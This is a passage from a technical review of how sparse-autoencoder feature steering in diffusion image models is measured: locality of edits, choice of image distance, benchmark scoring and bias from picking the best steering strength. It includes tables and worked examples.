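| −5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

### Reading the numbers

It is fairer to compare blocks at a similar inside change than at the same $\beta$, because the same $\beta$ produces much larger changes in some blocks than in others. Among settings with an inside change of roughly 70, the outside change is 16 for up.0.1 (at −5), 24 for up.0.0 (at −5) and 32 for mid.0 (at −10). For down.2.1, the smallest inside change is 101, with an outside change of 79. At about that level of inside change, the outside change is only 38 for up.0.0 and 35 for up.0.1. So down.2.1, which shapes the composition, changes the image more widely than the up blocks do, and its low ratio isn't just a result of stronger steering.

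The gap between the two up blocks is less consistent. It is clear when the researchers suppress features but small when they amplify them, with pairs of 68.6 / 21.9 and 63.6 / 23.3 at $\beta = 5$. Since $\beta = -10$ and $\beta = 10$ add vectors of equal length in opposite directions, the size of the edit can't explain why up.0.1 is more local under suppression. The layers after the block must respond differently to the two signs.

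The measured change also has a ceiling. In a separate test, the researchers found that pixels in images from random prompts lay on average 91 from the average colour. If colours varied independently and followed a roughly normal distribution, two unrelated pixels would differ by about $\sqrt{2} \times 91 \approx 128$. By this rough estimate, the values for down.2.1 at −10, 148 inside and 116 outside, are close to what swapping in a different picture would produce. Near that level, neither region can change much more, so the ratio is pushed towards 1. Consistent with this, doubling the strength from −5 to −10 raises the inside change by 71 percent in up.0.1 but by only 19 percent in down.2.1.

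For up.0.1, the changes outside the activation region range from 16 to 35, which is small on this scale. They are also smaller than the changes of 44 to 65 caused by replacing a whole block update with its SAE reconstruction. A change of 26.8, spread evenly over the three channels, is about 9 levels out of 255 per channel, which would be hard to see if it were uniform.

The table has no measure of spread between features. For most of their other block scores, the researchers sampled 1,280 features per block and gave standard deviations. Without that, readers cannot tell whether nearly all up.0.1 features are local or whether a very local majority offsets some that alter the whole picture. A ratio of averages also differs from an average of ratios. Suppose one feature changes the image by 200 inside and 50 outside, and another by 50 and 5. Their ratios are 4 and 10, which average 7, but the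 ratio of the averages is about 4.5.

The top 5 percent of images are those in which the feature is active most strongly or over the largest area. Because modulation adds a vector proportional to activation, the same $\beta$ would usually change a typical image less.

### What the 50 percent rule keeps

The researchers introduced the inside threshold to exclude weakly active areas. In many images it excludes nothing. The following patch counts are illustrative.

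| Active patches (of 256) | Inside | Dropped | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 216 |
| 128 | 128 | 0 | 128 |
| 200 | 128 | 72 | 56 |
| 256 | 128 | 128 | 0 |

With 40 active patches, the other 216 have an activation of zero, so even the weakest active patch has a higher activation than 84 percent of the image and counts as inside. The threshold excludes active patches only when the feature is active on more than half of the grid. With 200 active patches, the strongest 128 count as inside, and the weakest 72 count as outside along with the 56 inactive patches.

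So the same rule treats weak activations differently depending on the size of the region. A faint response at the edge of a small umbrella counts fully as inside, but an equally faint response is left out of the comparison when the feature covers most of the picture. If the feature is active everywhere, as style features can be, the picture has no outside region to measure.

Large regions are probably not rare in this test. When Surkov and colleagues ran prompts that matched the captions of down.2.1 features, each feature covered more than 30 percent of the area in 27 percent of images on average. The top 5 percent of images, chosen for high average activation, should have larger regions.

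### Keeping the patches that hold most of the activation

An alternative is to define the region by its share of the feature's total activation. Gu and colleagues rank an image's patches by how active the feature is and keep the smallest set that holds at least 80 percent of the total, with a minimum of four patches. In their work on vision encoders, they use this rule to choose which patches to intervene on, so that an edit skips those that contribute little to the feature. They don't use it to measure where an image changed, but it could be used that way.

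Suppose a feature is active at 40 patches: 10 with an activation of 8, 10 with 1.5 and 20 with 0.25. The activations sum to 100, and the ten strongest patches account for 80 of that. Suppose steering changes the image by 100 at the strong patches, 40 at the medium ones, 20 at the weak ones and 10 where the feature is inactive. The next table applies three published thresholds to this invented map. For all three, "outside" means the patches where the activation is zero.

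| Rule for "inside" | Patches | Inside change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than 50 percent of patches (Surkov and colleagues) | 40 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Above 0.1 on a map rescaled to 0–1 (Tinaz and colleagues) | 20 | 70 | 7.0 |
| Smallest set with 80 percent of the activation (Gu and colleagues) | 10 | 100 | 10.0 |

The ratio more than doubles without any change to the images. No single rule is correct, but the 80 percent rule has the advantage of following where the activation is. The region is small for a feature with one strong spot and a wide, faint halo, and large for a feature that is evenly active.

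The rule needs two adjustments before it can be used for measurement. The minimum of four patches is harmless for Gu and colleagues, because scaling the existing activation doesn't edit inactive patches. In a measurement, it would count inactive patches as inside the region whenever a feature is active at fewer than four positions. The experimenter also has to decide how to treat the patches that hold the remaining 20 percent of the activation. Modulation still edits them, so counting them as outside would mix direct effects of the edit with change that spread from elsewhere. Leaving them out of both the inside and outside averages, as the locality test does with its dropped patches, avoids this.

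### A small average over a large area

Averages per pixel hide how much of the picture each region covers. Take the up.0.1 result at $\beta = -10$, with 125.0 inside and 26.8 outside, and suppose again that the feature is active at 40 of the 256 patches. Every patch has the same number of pixels, so multiplying by patches gives the total change in arbitrary units:

$$40 \times 125.0 = 5{,}000, \qquad 216 \times 26.8 \approx 5{,}789$$

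Although the change per pixel is 4.7 times higher inside, 54 percent of the total lies outside. The two totals would be equal at about 45 active patches, or 18 percent of the image. For any smaller region, most of the change is outside. The same patch counts, which are again only illustrative, give these shares for the other blocks:

| Block, β = −10 | Ratio per pixel | Share of total change outside |
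|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 1.3 | 81% |
| mid.0 | 2.1 | 72% |
| up.0.0 | 2.7 | 66% |
| up.0.1 | 4.7 | 54% |

The area outside the active region makes up 84 percent of the image, so if the whole image changed evenly, 84 percent of the change would fall outside. The outside share for down.2.1 is close to that figure, and the share for up.0.1 is far from it. A feature's effect can be concentrated in the active region even when most of the total change falls outside it.

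An average also doesn't show where the change outside the region is. If the 40 active patches form a block of five by eight, 30 patches border it. An outside average of 26.8 could come from a faint tint over the whole background, or from a change of 100 in the bordering patches and 15 everywhere else, since $(30 \times 100 + 186 \times 15)/216 \approx 26.8$. In the second case, most of the outside change may just be the edge of the edited object, which the 32-pixel patches are too coarse to follow.

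### How change reaches positions the edit did not touch

Modulation adds nothing where the feature is inactive, so in a one-step model any change outside the activation region must come from later processing, which can spread the change there in several ways.

Self-attention spreads a change fastest, since an altered patch can affect the far corner of the image in the next transformer block. Convolutions are slower because a 3 by 3 convolution moves information by only one grid position per layer, which is 32 pixels on a 16 by 16 grid and fewer once the U-Net enlarges the grid. Normalization layers can add a slight change everywhere, because they rescale activations using statistics computed over many positions. The image decoder then turns the latent into pixels with more convolutions, which blur the edge of any change.

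The later a block comes, the fewer of these layers follow it. Seven of SDXL Turbo's eleven transformer blocks come after down.2.1, six after mid.0, five after up.0.0 and four after up.0.1. The locality ratios at −10 rise in this order. The usual explanation is that composition features have wide effects and style features have local ones, but some of the pattern could come from each block's place in the network alone. Adding random vectors of matched length at the same positions in each block would help separate these explanations.

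In *MotifFlow*, Xie and Kitahara (2026) measured how far a local change travels in one pass through the network. They did this as a diagnostic for style transfer, in which they inject attention features from a style image into a model. They added random vectors, each as large as the layer's typical output, to the attention output at four well-separated positions and ran the rest of the network from the same latent. They then measured the squared change in the network's prediction at different distances from the nearest edited position, relative to the change at the edited positions. They averaged the results over 40 image pairs and over early, middle and late denoising steps.

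| Model | 16 pixels away | 128 pixels away |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net), with style injection | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| FLUX.1 (transformer), with style injection | 0.077 | 0.071 |
| FLUX.1, normal operation | 0.199 | 0.063 |

The last row is the relevant one for feature steering in FLUX.1, because style injection removes the position codes from many of the model's attention layers. In normal operation, the effect is strongest nearby and falls off slowly with distance. Xie and Kitahara also measured the share of each position's attention to the image that goes to the 3 by 3 patch neighbourhood around it. This share was 18.9 percent with position codes and 4.6 percent without, so even with the codes, about four fifths of the attention goes outside that neighbourhood.

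A squared change of 0.063 per cell, relative to the edited cell, adds up because many cells lie at the same distance. In a 512-pixel image with 16-pixel cells, 64 cells lie 128 pixels from a central cell, measuring distance by the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. Together they would have $64 \times 0.063 \approx 4$ times the squared change of the edited cell. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same sum is about 0.8 times. Absolute differences, such as the Manhattan distance, make the spread look larger still, because the square root of 0.063 is 0.25.

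These figures show that changes far from the edit are normal in a diffusion transformer, even when the edit is random and confined to a few positions. They don't allow an exact comparison of the two architectures because the U-Net result comes from a run with style injection. They also measure change only in the network's prediction, before the image decoder and any later steps.

In a multi-step model, each step after the edit starts from the altered latent and spreads the change again. If the experimenter recomputes the activation map at every step, the feature can become active at new positions, which modulation then edits directly. For example, a region that starts with 40 patches and gains five at each step would cover 140 after 20 steps. The outside region should include only positions where the feature had zero activation at every steered step, so that it contains no direct edits.

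### Choosing the image distance

An advantage of pixel distance is that each pixel has a definite location, so the average inside the region uses no information from outside it, and vice versa. Pixel distance is also easy to check by hand.

The weakness of pixel distance is that it measures colour values, not what a viewer notices. Turning a patch from orange (255, 165, 0) to blue (0, 0, 255) gives a distance of 675. Brightening a whole grey background by ten levels, which few people would spot, gives 30 at every pixel. If a black and white striped shirt shifts sideways by one stripe, the distance on the shirt is the maximum of 765, although the shirt looks the same. This affects comparisons between blocks. Style features recolour things in place, so pixel distance fairly reflects their effect. Composition features move things, so the distance depends on the contrast between the object and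 whatever was behind it.

LPIPS is more tolerant of small shifts because it compares activations of a vision network and not raw colours. The price is less precise location. Each of those activations depends on a patch of the image, so a change just inside the region's border raises the score just outside it. Restricting LPIPS to the outside area can also mean different things:

- The experimenter can compute a map of LPIPS values and average it over the outside positions. Changes from inside then leak across the border.
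- They can paste the original's inside pixels into the steered image and compute ordinary LPIPS on the result. Nothing leaks from inside, but the pasted edge can create a visible seam, and the identical inside area lowers the average.

The second effect can be large, because including the pasted region lowers the average. Ignoring the seam, a score of 0.10 over the whole picture corresponds to about 0.12 over the outside area if the pasted region covers 16 percent of the image, and to 0.25 if it covers 60 percent. Scores from the two procedures shouldn't appear in the same table because they aren't directly comparable.

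Neither distance distinguishes a change in appearance from a change in layout. Xie and Kitahara check layout separately by correlating heavily blurred greyscale versions of the two images, so that only coarse layout counts. With position codes removed at the injection layers, their stylized images had an LPIPS of 0.53 from the originals, a big change, but a layout correlation of 0.93. With the codes left in place, LPIPS rose to 0.81 and the layout correlation fell to 0.51, because the outputs had started to copy the composition of the style image. A high correlation suggests that the original activation region still fits the steered image. When the correlation is low, objects may have moved, and the average inside the region may be comparing an object in the original with background in the steered image.

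An edit can look better than it is if it moves an object instead of deleting it, which Surkov and colleagues found to be a common failure in RIEBench. The change inside the region would be high, as it should be for a deletion. The failure would show only outside the region, as a local peak that an average over the whole background could easily hide.

### Other models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the locality test on a multi-step model or a diffusion transformer. Surkov and colleagues judged their multi-step interventions in SDXL by eye.

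The benchmark of Xu and colleagues comes closest. It covers two one-step diffusion transformers and one multi-step model, and the researchers measured LPIPS outside the target object. They used the same object mask for intervention and measurement, so the feature's activation region played no part. Inside the mask, they measured how much closer the object came to the request, not how much it changed, so their results don't give a ratio of inside to outside change. They also regenerated each image from the same noise with a prompt that described the desired result, which provides a useful scale for comparison with steering.

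| LPIPS outside the object | SANA-Sprint (one step) | Nitro-1-PixArt (one step) | SANA (multi-step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, same noise | 0.393 | 0.290 | 0.421 |
| Reference direction from paired generations | 0.147 | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| One SAE feature, average of 15 dictionaries | 0.160 | 0.052 | 0.239 |

Changing the prompt altered the image outside the activation region more than steering did. Steering with a single feature, chosen by contrastive retrieval, caused 41 percent as much outside change as a new prompt in SANA-Sprint, 18 percent in Nitro and 57 percent in SANA. This is good evidence that masked steering keeps an edit more local than a new prompt does. It is weaker evidence that the features themselves are responsible, because the reference direction, which uses no SAE, does about as well under the same mask.

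Locality depended much more on the generator than on the dictionary. The 15 dictionaries scored from 0.153 to 0.176 in SANA-Sprint and from 0.047 to 0.056 in Nitro (lower is more local), so even the highest score in Nitro was about a third of the lowest in SANA-Sprint. The edits in Nitro also had less effect on their targets, which may explain part of the difference.

For each image, Xu and colleagues chose the strength with the largest gain on the target and measured the change outside the activation region at that strength, so these values do not represent the least disturbance that steering can achieve. A weaker edit might have disturbed the rest of the image much less with a slightly smaller gain.

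### A recipe for reporting locality

1. Name the region (activation region, intervention mask or object mask) and take it from the original image. For an activation region, give the threshold and show the result for at least one other threshold.
2. Define "outside" as zero activation at every steered step, and state how many patches fall inside, outside and in neither group. Leave out images in which the feature is active everywhere, and say how many there were.
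3. Label the columns "inside" and "outside" separately instead of putting pairs of numbers in one cell.
4. Give the inside and outside averages along with their ratio. A ratio of 4 could come from 200 and 50 or from 4 and 1, and the second pair would be invisible.
5. Add the share of the total change that lies outside, next to the share of the image that the outside covers.
6. Plot the change against distance from the edge of the region. A band one patch wide around the region deserves its own figure, because the map is too coarse to say which side of the border it belongs to.
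7. Use a pixel distance for location and LPIPS for visibility, and explain how the mask enters the LPIPS calculation. Check the layout correlation before trusting either one.
8. Test several strengths, and compare features or blocks at a similar inside change. Include a run at $\beta = -1$, which removes the feature exactly, since the published test starts at five times that strength.
9. Compute the ratio for each feature first, then report the median and the spread across features. Treat several images of one feature as repeated measurements of that feature and not as independent evidence.
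10. Show a few difference images, including the feature with the lowest ratio.

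## Measuring whether the image changed in the intended way

A change can stay inside the activation region and still be the wrong change. If an experimenter adds a feature to turn a dress red and the dress turns brown, the ratio of inside to outside change may still be high. Judging the edit therefore takes two scores, one for how much closer the image came to the intended result and one for how much else changed. Both are needed because an entirely new picture of a red dress would do well on the first score, and an edit with zero strength would do well on the second.

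### Moving features between paired images

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench (representation-based image editing benchmark) to get both scores. Its prompts come from PIE-Bench, an older benchmark for image editing, where each example has an original prompt and an edit prompt. Surkov and colleagues left out its "random" category, and the 296 pairs they kept are divided as follows:

| Edit category | Examples kept |
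|---|---|
| Change object | 36 |
| Add object | 27 |
| Delete object | 43 |
| Change content | 21 |
| Change pose | 20 |
| Change colour | 30 |
| Change material | 26 |
| Change background | 46 |
| Change style | 47 |

Each pair of prompts produces two images from the same noise, such as the bunny (original prompt) and the pig (edit prompt) in the earlier example. After ranking the features, the researchers use SDXL Turbo to generate the bunny image again, still with the original prompt. As it runs, they add the top-ranked features where the pig was and, in most categories, subtract the bottom-ranked ones where the bunny was.

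Adding an object requires different rules from deleting one. An object to be added has no outline in the original image, so the researchers use its outline from the other image for both images. To delete an object, they compare the features inside it with those in the rest of the image, then subtract the object's features and add the background's.

The benchmark measures the intended effect as the CLIP similarity between the edited image and the edit prompt. It uses LPIPS to measure how much the edited image differs from the original. Moving more features, or moving them at a higher strength, usually increases both, so each method produces a series of points rather than a single score. The better method has higher CLIP similarity at the same LPIPS.

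### SAE features, neurons and dense steering

The researchers compared SAE features with two alternatives. The first moves individual neurons from the same transformer blocks. Each block has ten layers of 5,120 neurons, or 51,200 in total, which is ten times the number of SAE features. The second, dense steering, moves the whole block update from one image to the other without decomposing it.

SAE features gave higher CLIP similarity for a given LPIPS in every category except deleting objects. The researchers add that dense steering is nonetheless highly effective, and that the SAE edits approach it as more features are moved at a strength of 1. The second observation follows from how an SAE works. If $s_\rho^{\text{src}}$ and $s_\rho^{\text{tgt}}$ are a feature's activations in the pig and bunny images, then moving every feature adds

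$$\sum_\rho \left(s_\rho^{\text{src}} - s_\rho^{\text{tgt}}\right)\mathbf{f}_\rho \;\approx\; \Delta D^{\text{src}} - \Delta D^{\text{tgt}}$$

The right-hand side is the vector that dense steering adds, and the two sides differ only by the SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE can therefore improve on dense steering only by leaving out part of that vector. The pig and the bunny may also differ by accident in their lighting or the tilt of their heads. Dense steering transfers these differences along with the snout, while a good selection of features can transfer the snout alone. The advantage of SAE steering in eight categories is evidence that the top-ranked features produce more of the intended change, relative to their effect on the image, than the full difference does.

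Deletion may fail because the model is still conditioned on the original prompt, which includes the object. Later layers and steps can then draw the object somewhere else, which would fit the common failure in which it moves. The CLIP score may also be a poor measure of deletion. An edit prompt such as "a wooden table" already fits a picture of a table with a cup on it quite well, so removing the cup may raise the similarity only slightly.

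RIEBench computes LPIPS over the whole image, so it penalizes the intended change as well as any unintended ones. Suppose the object to be edited covers 20 percent of the image. A clean edit with a local LPIPS of 0.5 on the object and 0 elsewhere scores $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. A messy edit with 0.3 on the object and 0.05 elsewhere also scores $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10$. Only the CLIP score can distinguish these edits. For edits to background or style, most of the LPIPS score comes from the intended change.

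### Scoring the object and its surroundings separately

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the intended effect on the target object and the damage outside it. They point out that PIE-Bench itself had masks for scoring the edited region and the background separately.

The benchmark has 100 target concepts, 20 in each of five categories: colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or geometry. The edits are small, such as changing straight hair to curly hair or a closed umbrella to an open one. Each concept appears in ten contexts, for a total of 1,000 cases. In five contexts the original prompt doesn't specify the attribute ("a single rose in a garden with morning dew"), and in the other five it specifies a conflicting one ("a single closed rose bud"). The target text for both rose prompts is "rose in full bloom".

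To measure the intended effect, the researchers draw a box around the object in the original image, widen it by 15 percent of its width and height on each side, and crop both images to it. Write $s(I)$ for the cosine similarity between the SigLIP 2 embeddings of the target text and the crop of image $I$. If $I$ is the original and $I'$ the steered image, the target gain is

$$s(I') - s(I)$$

If the crop of the original has a similarity of 0.080 to "red dress" and the crop of the steered image has 0.110, the gain is 0.030. The paper multiplies all scores by 1,000, so this would appear as 30.

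To measure change outside the object, they expand the object mask by 12 pixels in every direction, compute a map of LPIPS values, and average it over the area outside the expanded mask.

Neither region is exact. The widened box has $1.3 \times 1.3 = 1.69$ times the area of the tight one, so an object that fills 70 percent of the tight box fills only 41 percent of the crop. The rest is background, so a reddish tint on the wall behind a dress could raise the score for "red dress".

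The 12-pixel margin is also narrower than a grid position. The images are 1,024 pixels wide, and SANA-Sprint divides them into a 32 by 32 grid, so each position covers 32 by 32 pixels. A steered position on the border can extend past the margin, so the benchmark counts part of the directly edited area as outside. Nitro's positions are half as wide, so less of the edited area can extend past the margin, which could explain a small part of its much lower outside change.

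### How well single features did

Every combination of dictionary, generator and retrieval method produced a positive average gain, from 13.8 to 33.4. The next table gives the result for the dictionary with the highest gain on each generator, along with results for the dense reference direction and regeneration with the desired prompt. All values are multiplied by 1,000.

| Generator | Method | Target gain | Outside change |
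|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | One SAE feature | 33.4 | 165.6 |
| SANA-Sprint | Reference direction | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| SANA-Sprint | New prompt, same noise | 37.9 | 392.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | One SAE feature | 22.6 | 54.3 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Reference direction | 29.0 | 59.5 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | New prompt, same noise | 36.4 | 289.6 |
| SANA | One SAE feature | 30.0 | 242.0 |
| SANA | Reference direction | 34.8 | 219.2 |
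| SANA | New prompt, same noise | 39.3 | 421.1 |

On SANA-Sprint, the single feature achieved 88 percent of the new prompt's gain with 42 percent of its outside change, which is impressive for one direction out of 18,432, chosen without generating the desired image. But the dense reference direction did better on both scores in both SANA and SANA-Sprint. For these edits, decomposing the activations made it possible to find a direction from text alone, but that direction was not better than the dense one. In Nitro, the feature had a lower gain and slightly less outside change than the reference direction, so neither is clearly better.

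Colours and textures were easier to change with one feature than states and shapes. This is plausible because opening an umbrella, for example, requires different changes in different places, while this method adds the same vector everywhere inside the mask.

On SANA-Sprint, contrastive retrieval raised the average gain from 21.8 to 30.6. The increase on SANA was similar (19.8 to 28.4), but on Nitro it was small (17.9 to 19.9). Outside change fell for 8 of the 15 dictionaries on SANA-Sprint and for 14 on Nitro, but rose for all 15 on SANA.

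The scores also share a source of error, because Xu and colleagues use SigLIP 2 to find the feature, choose its strength and score the result. If SigLIP 2 associates "wooden" with brown, it may select a feature that turns objects brown and then give a high score to a metal table that has only changed color. A second image-text model or human raters could catch such mistakes.

### The bias from choosing the best strength

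For each case and each noise seed, Xu and colleagues try ten strengths and keep the image with the highest target gain. They describe their results as best-of-sweep performance. This rule makes sense for an image editor, where a user can move a slider until the picture looks right, but it has two drawbacks as a measurement of what a feature does.

Reporting the highest gain across ten steering strengths inflates the result, because the highest of ten noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. Suppose a feature has no effect on the target, and its measured gains at the ten strengths vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The highest gain would still average about 15. In practice, neighbouring strengths produce similar images, so their scores are correlated and the inflation should be smaller. The unsteered image doesn't prevent this inflation, because its gain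 is zero by definition.

The inflation also differs between methods, because the reference direction gets ten attempts per case and the new prompt gets one. On SANA-Sprint, the reference direction leads by only 0.9 points, less than the new prompt's standard deviation of 1.6 across the three seeds. Its lead could easily come from the extra attempts.

The rule also ignores outside change except to break exact ties. In the earlier "red dress" example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the outside change for no gain. If the stronger edit had scored 0.0001 higher, the benchmark would have selected it and reported about twice as much outside change for the same feature.

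This can reverse a comparison. Suppose an experimenter tests two features at three levels of outside change:

| Outside change | Gain, feature A | Gain, feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 16 |
| 100 | 30 | 24 |
| 200 | 31 | 23 |

Feature A has a higher gain than feature B at every level of outside change. Choosing by gain makes A look stronger but B more precise, because it gives a gain of 31 and an outside change of 200 for A, and a gain of 24 and an outside change of 100 for B.

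A similar effect may have influenced the comparison between retrieval methods. If a relevant feature keeps improving the score as its strength rises, the rule will select high strengths for it. An irrelevant feature may get its best score by chance at a low strength, where it does little damage. The higher outside change of contrastive retrieval on SANA could therefore be partly due to stronger edits. Checking this would require the strengths chosen in each case, because the reported averages are not enough.

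Choosing the strength on some images and measuring the result on others would remove the inflation. For example, an experimenter could pick the strength on two noise seeds and report the gain on a third. Fixing the problem with outside change requires comparing methods at the same amount of image change.

### Comparing methods at equal image change

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* makes such a comparison on all 296 RIEBench pairs with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers steer the original generation toward the edit prompt at four strengths, measured relative to the usual variation of the activations. At each strength, they average the gain in CLIP similarity and the LPIPS distance from the original over all pairs. They estimate the gain at LPIPS values of 0.15 and 0.25 by interpolating linearly between the neighbouring strengths. For example,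 if one strength gave an LPIPS of 0.10 and a gain of 0.12, and the next gave 0.20 and 0.24, the estimated gain at 0.15 would be 0.18.

These are the results for seven of the ten methods. The per-step SAEs shown have ten active features at each step, so they have about as many active features in total as the residualized SAE.

| Method | Gain at LPIPS 0.15 | Gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Residualized SAE | 0.184 | 0.337 |
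| Separate SAEs per step, residuals | 0.198 | 0.365 |
| Separate SAEs per step, raw activations | 0.190 | 0.387 |
| One SAE on the whole raw series | 0.146 | 0.330 |
| One-step SAE reused at every step | 0.135 | 0.251 |
| Dictionary shared across steps | 0.106 | 0.204 |
| Dense steering, no dictionary | 0.139 | 0.319 |

The ranking means little because the uncertainty is large. The 95 percent interval for the residualized SAE at an LPIPS of 0.15 runs from 0.058 to 0.304, which includes every other value in that column. When the researchers compared the residualized SAE with each of the other methods, only its advantage over the shared dictionary at an LPIPS of 0.25 was clearly different from zero. They conclude that steering at matched distortion does not distinguish between the designs.

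The gains are also probably reported in hundredths of a unit of cosine similarity. In the caption test on SDXL Turbo, even images generated directly from a caption had an average similarity of only 0.25 to it, so the best method's gain of 0.387 would be implausible on the same scale. If the gains are in hundredths, that method improved the similarity by only about 0.004. Edits this weak would make it hard to tell good dictionaries from bad ones.

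Dense steering did about as well as most of the dictionaries here, whereas SAE features had an advantage in the original RIEBench test. These results are compatible because Surkov and colleagues moved a limited number of top-ranked features, while this test moves the full difference between the two SAE codes. Moving the full difference should come close to dense steering whatever the dictionary, by the equation for moving every feature. This test therefore compares how well the dictionaries represent the whole difference and leaves out feature selection, where an SAE can help. The two tests also use different generators and steer different layers.

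Two methods matched on average LPIPS can still change individual images by different amounts. One might change every image by 0.15, while the other changes half of them by 0.30 and leaves the rest unchanged. Matching on whole-image LPIPS also counts the intended change as damage.

Matching methods on the change outside the object would be better. Xu and colleagues already have the images for this, because they generated every case at ten strengths. They could estimate each feature's gain at an outside change of, say, 50 and 100 to see directly whether contrastive retrieval reduces precision.

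### Steering through a model that describes activations

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) also compare methods under a limit on image change. They train a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions about an image from the diffusion model's activations while it is still generating the image. Their method does not use an SAE.

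The diffusion model is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, run for 28 steps. A small convolutional network condenses the diffusion model's 1,024 activation vectors into 64, which go to the language model along with a question such as "What color is the capital letter A?" The training data has about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 generated images. The researchers train separate readers for steps 6, 13 and 21.

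At all three steps, the reader answered questions about the finished image more accurately than a vision-language model that saw the diffusion model's current estimate of the image. When the researchers swapped in activations from a different image, the reader's accuracy was low, so it was not just guessing from the questions. Its answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were already good at step 6 and improved little afterwards, while those about textures, clothing and colours improved much more.

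A reader could give correct answers by relying on patterns in the activations that have no effect on the picture. To test this, the researchers used its answers to steer. They write questions with a desired answer $a^+$ and an undesired one $a^-$, for instance "What medium is the image made in?" with "Pencil" and "Photography". With $\ell$ for the average log-likelihood per token that the reader gives an answer, the loss for one question is

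$$\text{softplus}\left(-\left(\ell(a^+) - \ell(a^-)\right)\right), \qquad \text{softplus}(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$$

If the log-likelihoods are −2 for "Pencil" and −1 for "Photography", the loss is about 1.31. If they become −1 and −3, the loss falls to about 0.13. Training changes only a LoRA, a set of small weight matrices added to the diffusion model, until the activations lead the reader to give the desired answer. A second loss term keeps the reader's answers about the main subject and framing close to what they were before.

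The researchers trained one LoRA for each of eight attributes: watercolour, ink drawing, anime, pencil sketch, sepia, a minimal composition, golden-hour light and rain. They tested each on 32 new prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each steered image had the attribute. To measure how much the image had changed, they used DreamSim, a perceptual distance modelled on human judgments of similarity. They tried several strengths for each method and attribute, then reported the highest success rate within each of three limits on average DreamSim distance: 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

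| Method | DreamSim ≤ 0.3 | DreamSim ≤ 0.4 | DreamSim ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained through the activation reader | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |
| Concept Sliders | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
| LoRA trained through a vision-language model | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |

Concept Sliders, an existing method, trains a LoRA from a pair of opposing phrases, such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". The vision-language model in the last row takes the estimated image at step 6 as input and is otherwise trained like the activation reader.

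The activation reader leads Concept Sliders by only 14 images out of 256 with the loosest limit, but by 61 with the tightest. A comparison without limits might have shown the methods as nearly equal, without revealing that the activation reader achieves the attribute with much smaller changes.

However, part of the gap at the tightest limit may come from the choice of strengths. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths for the activation reader and only four for Concept Sliders, each double the one before. If a slider changed the image by 0.20 at one strength and 0.35 at the next, only the weaker edit would fall within the limit, but a strength in between might have reached 0.30 with a higher success rate. Estimating success at exactly 0.30, as in the RIEBench comparison, would reduce this problem. The vision-language model was tested at the same six strengths as the activation reader,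 so its much lower scores are stronger evidence that the activations provide better guidance than the blurry early image.

The researchers also chose the strengths on the same images that they used to report success. This can favour lucky results, even with the limit on how much an image may change. With six strengths and 32 images per attribute, it probably inflates the reported success only modestly.

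DreamSim, like LPIPS, doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. Turning a photograph into a pencil sketch has to change the whole picture, so a DreamSim limit of 0.3 may rule out a perfect sketch. Yamamoto and colleagues' judge also recorded each image's main subject, its framing and whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, but their success rate uses only the answer about the attribute. They could have used the other answers to measure unwanted changes directly, by counting how often a portrait stayed a portrait after steering.

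They checked for damage more directly in an experiment that replaced the outputs of selected attention heads and other components with those from a second generation. The researchers used the reader to pick the most important of 1,375 components for an attribute such as the colour of a door. The judge also compared each result with the two normal images, and an image with no recognizable object or scene counted as a failure even if it had the right attribute. Replacing the top four components gave the image the second generation's attribute in 56 percent of 80 test cases, and replacing the top 32 did so in 86 percent. For randomly chosen components, the figures were 8 and 13 percent. The same check would be useful for feature steering at high strengths, where a picture reduced to orange texture might still score well for "orange".

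## Turning on a feature with an empty prompt

In most of the experiments so far, a prompt determined much of the picture, and the feature only modified it. If a button feature adds buttons to a sloth in a tuxedo, the result may depend on the tuxedo. To see what a feature does by itself, Surkov and colleagues gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt and replaced one block's entire contribution with a single feature. In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, they call this kind of test new to interpretability research and say that nobody had explored it in language models.

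### Three meanings of "unconditional"

Researchers use the word "unconditional" for three different situations, and a result from one may not hold in the others.

With an empty prompt, the model uses the text encoder's vectors for an empty string throughout generation. Surkov and colleagues used this setting.

The unprompted pass of classifier-free guidance, which *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* also calls unconditional, uses the same empty-string vectors, but its latent comes from a generation that has a prompt. At the first step the latent is pure noise, so this pass has no information about the prompt. From the second step onwards, the latent reflects the earlier guided steps. If the prompt is "a red dress", the unprompted pass at step 30 receives a noisy picture of a red dress.

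A model trained without conditioning, such as a network trained only on photographs of faces, has no text input. Its training data determine the general subject of the image, as a prompt would, so the face network generates a face from any starting noise.

### Replacing a block's update with one feature

A block normally adds its update $\Delta D_{ij}$ to the incoming activations $D^{in}_{ij}$. The empty-prompt intervention replaces that update with a multiple of one feature direction:

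$$D^{out\prime}_{ij} = D^{in}_{ij} + \gamma\, k\, \mu_\rho\, \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

The factors are as follows:

- $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ is the feature direction, which has length one.
- $\mu_\rho$ is the feature's average activation over the positions where it is active, measured on 50,000 generated images. It adjusts for the fact that some features typically have much higher activations than others.
- $k$ is the number of features the SAE allows at each position, which is 10 here. The other nine are now missing, and multiplying by $k$ is meant to make up for their coefficients.
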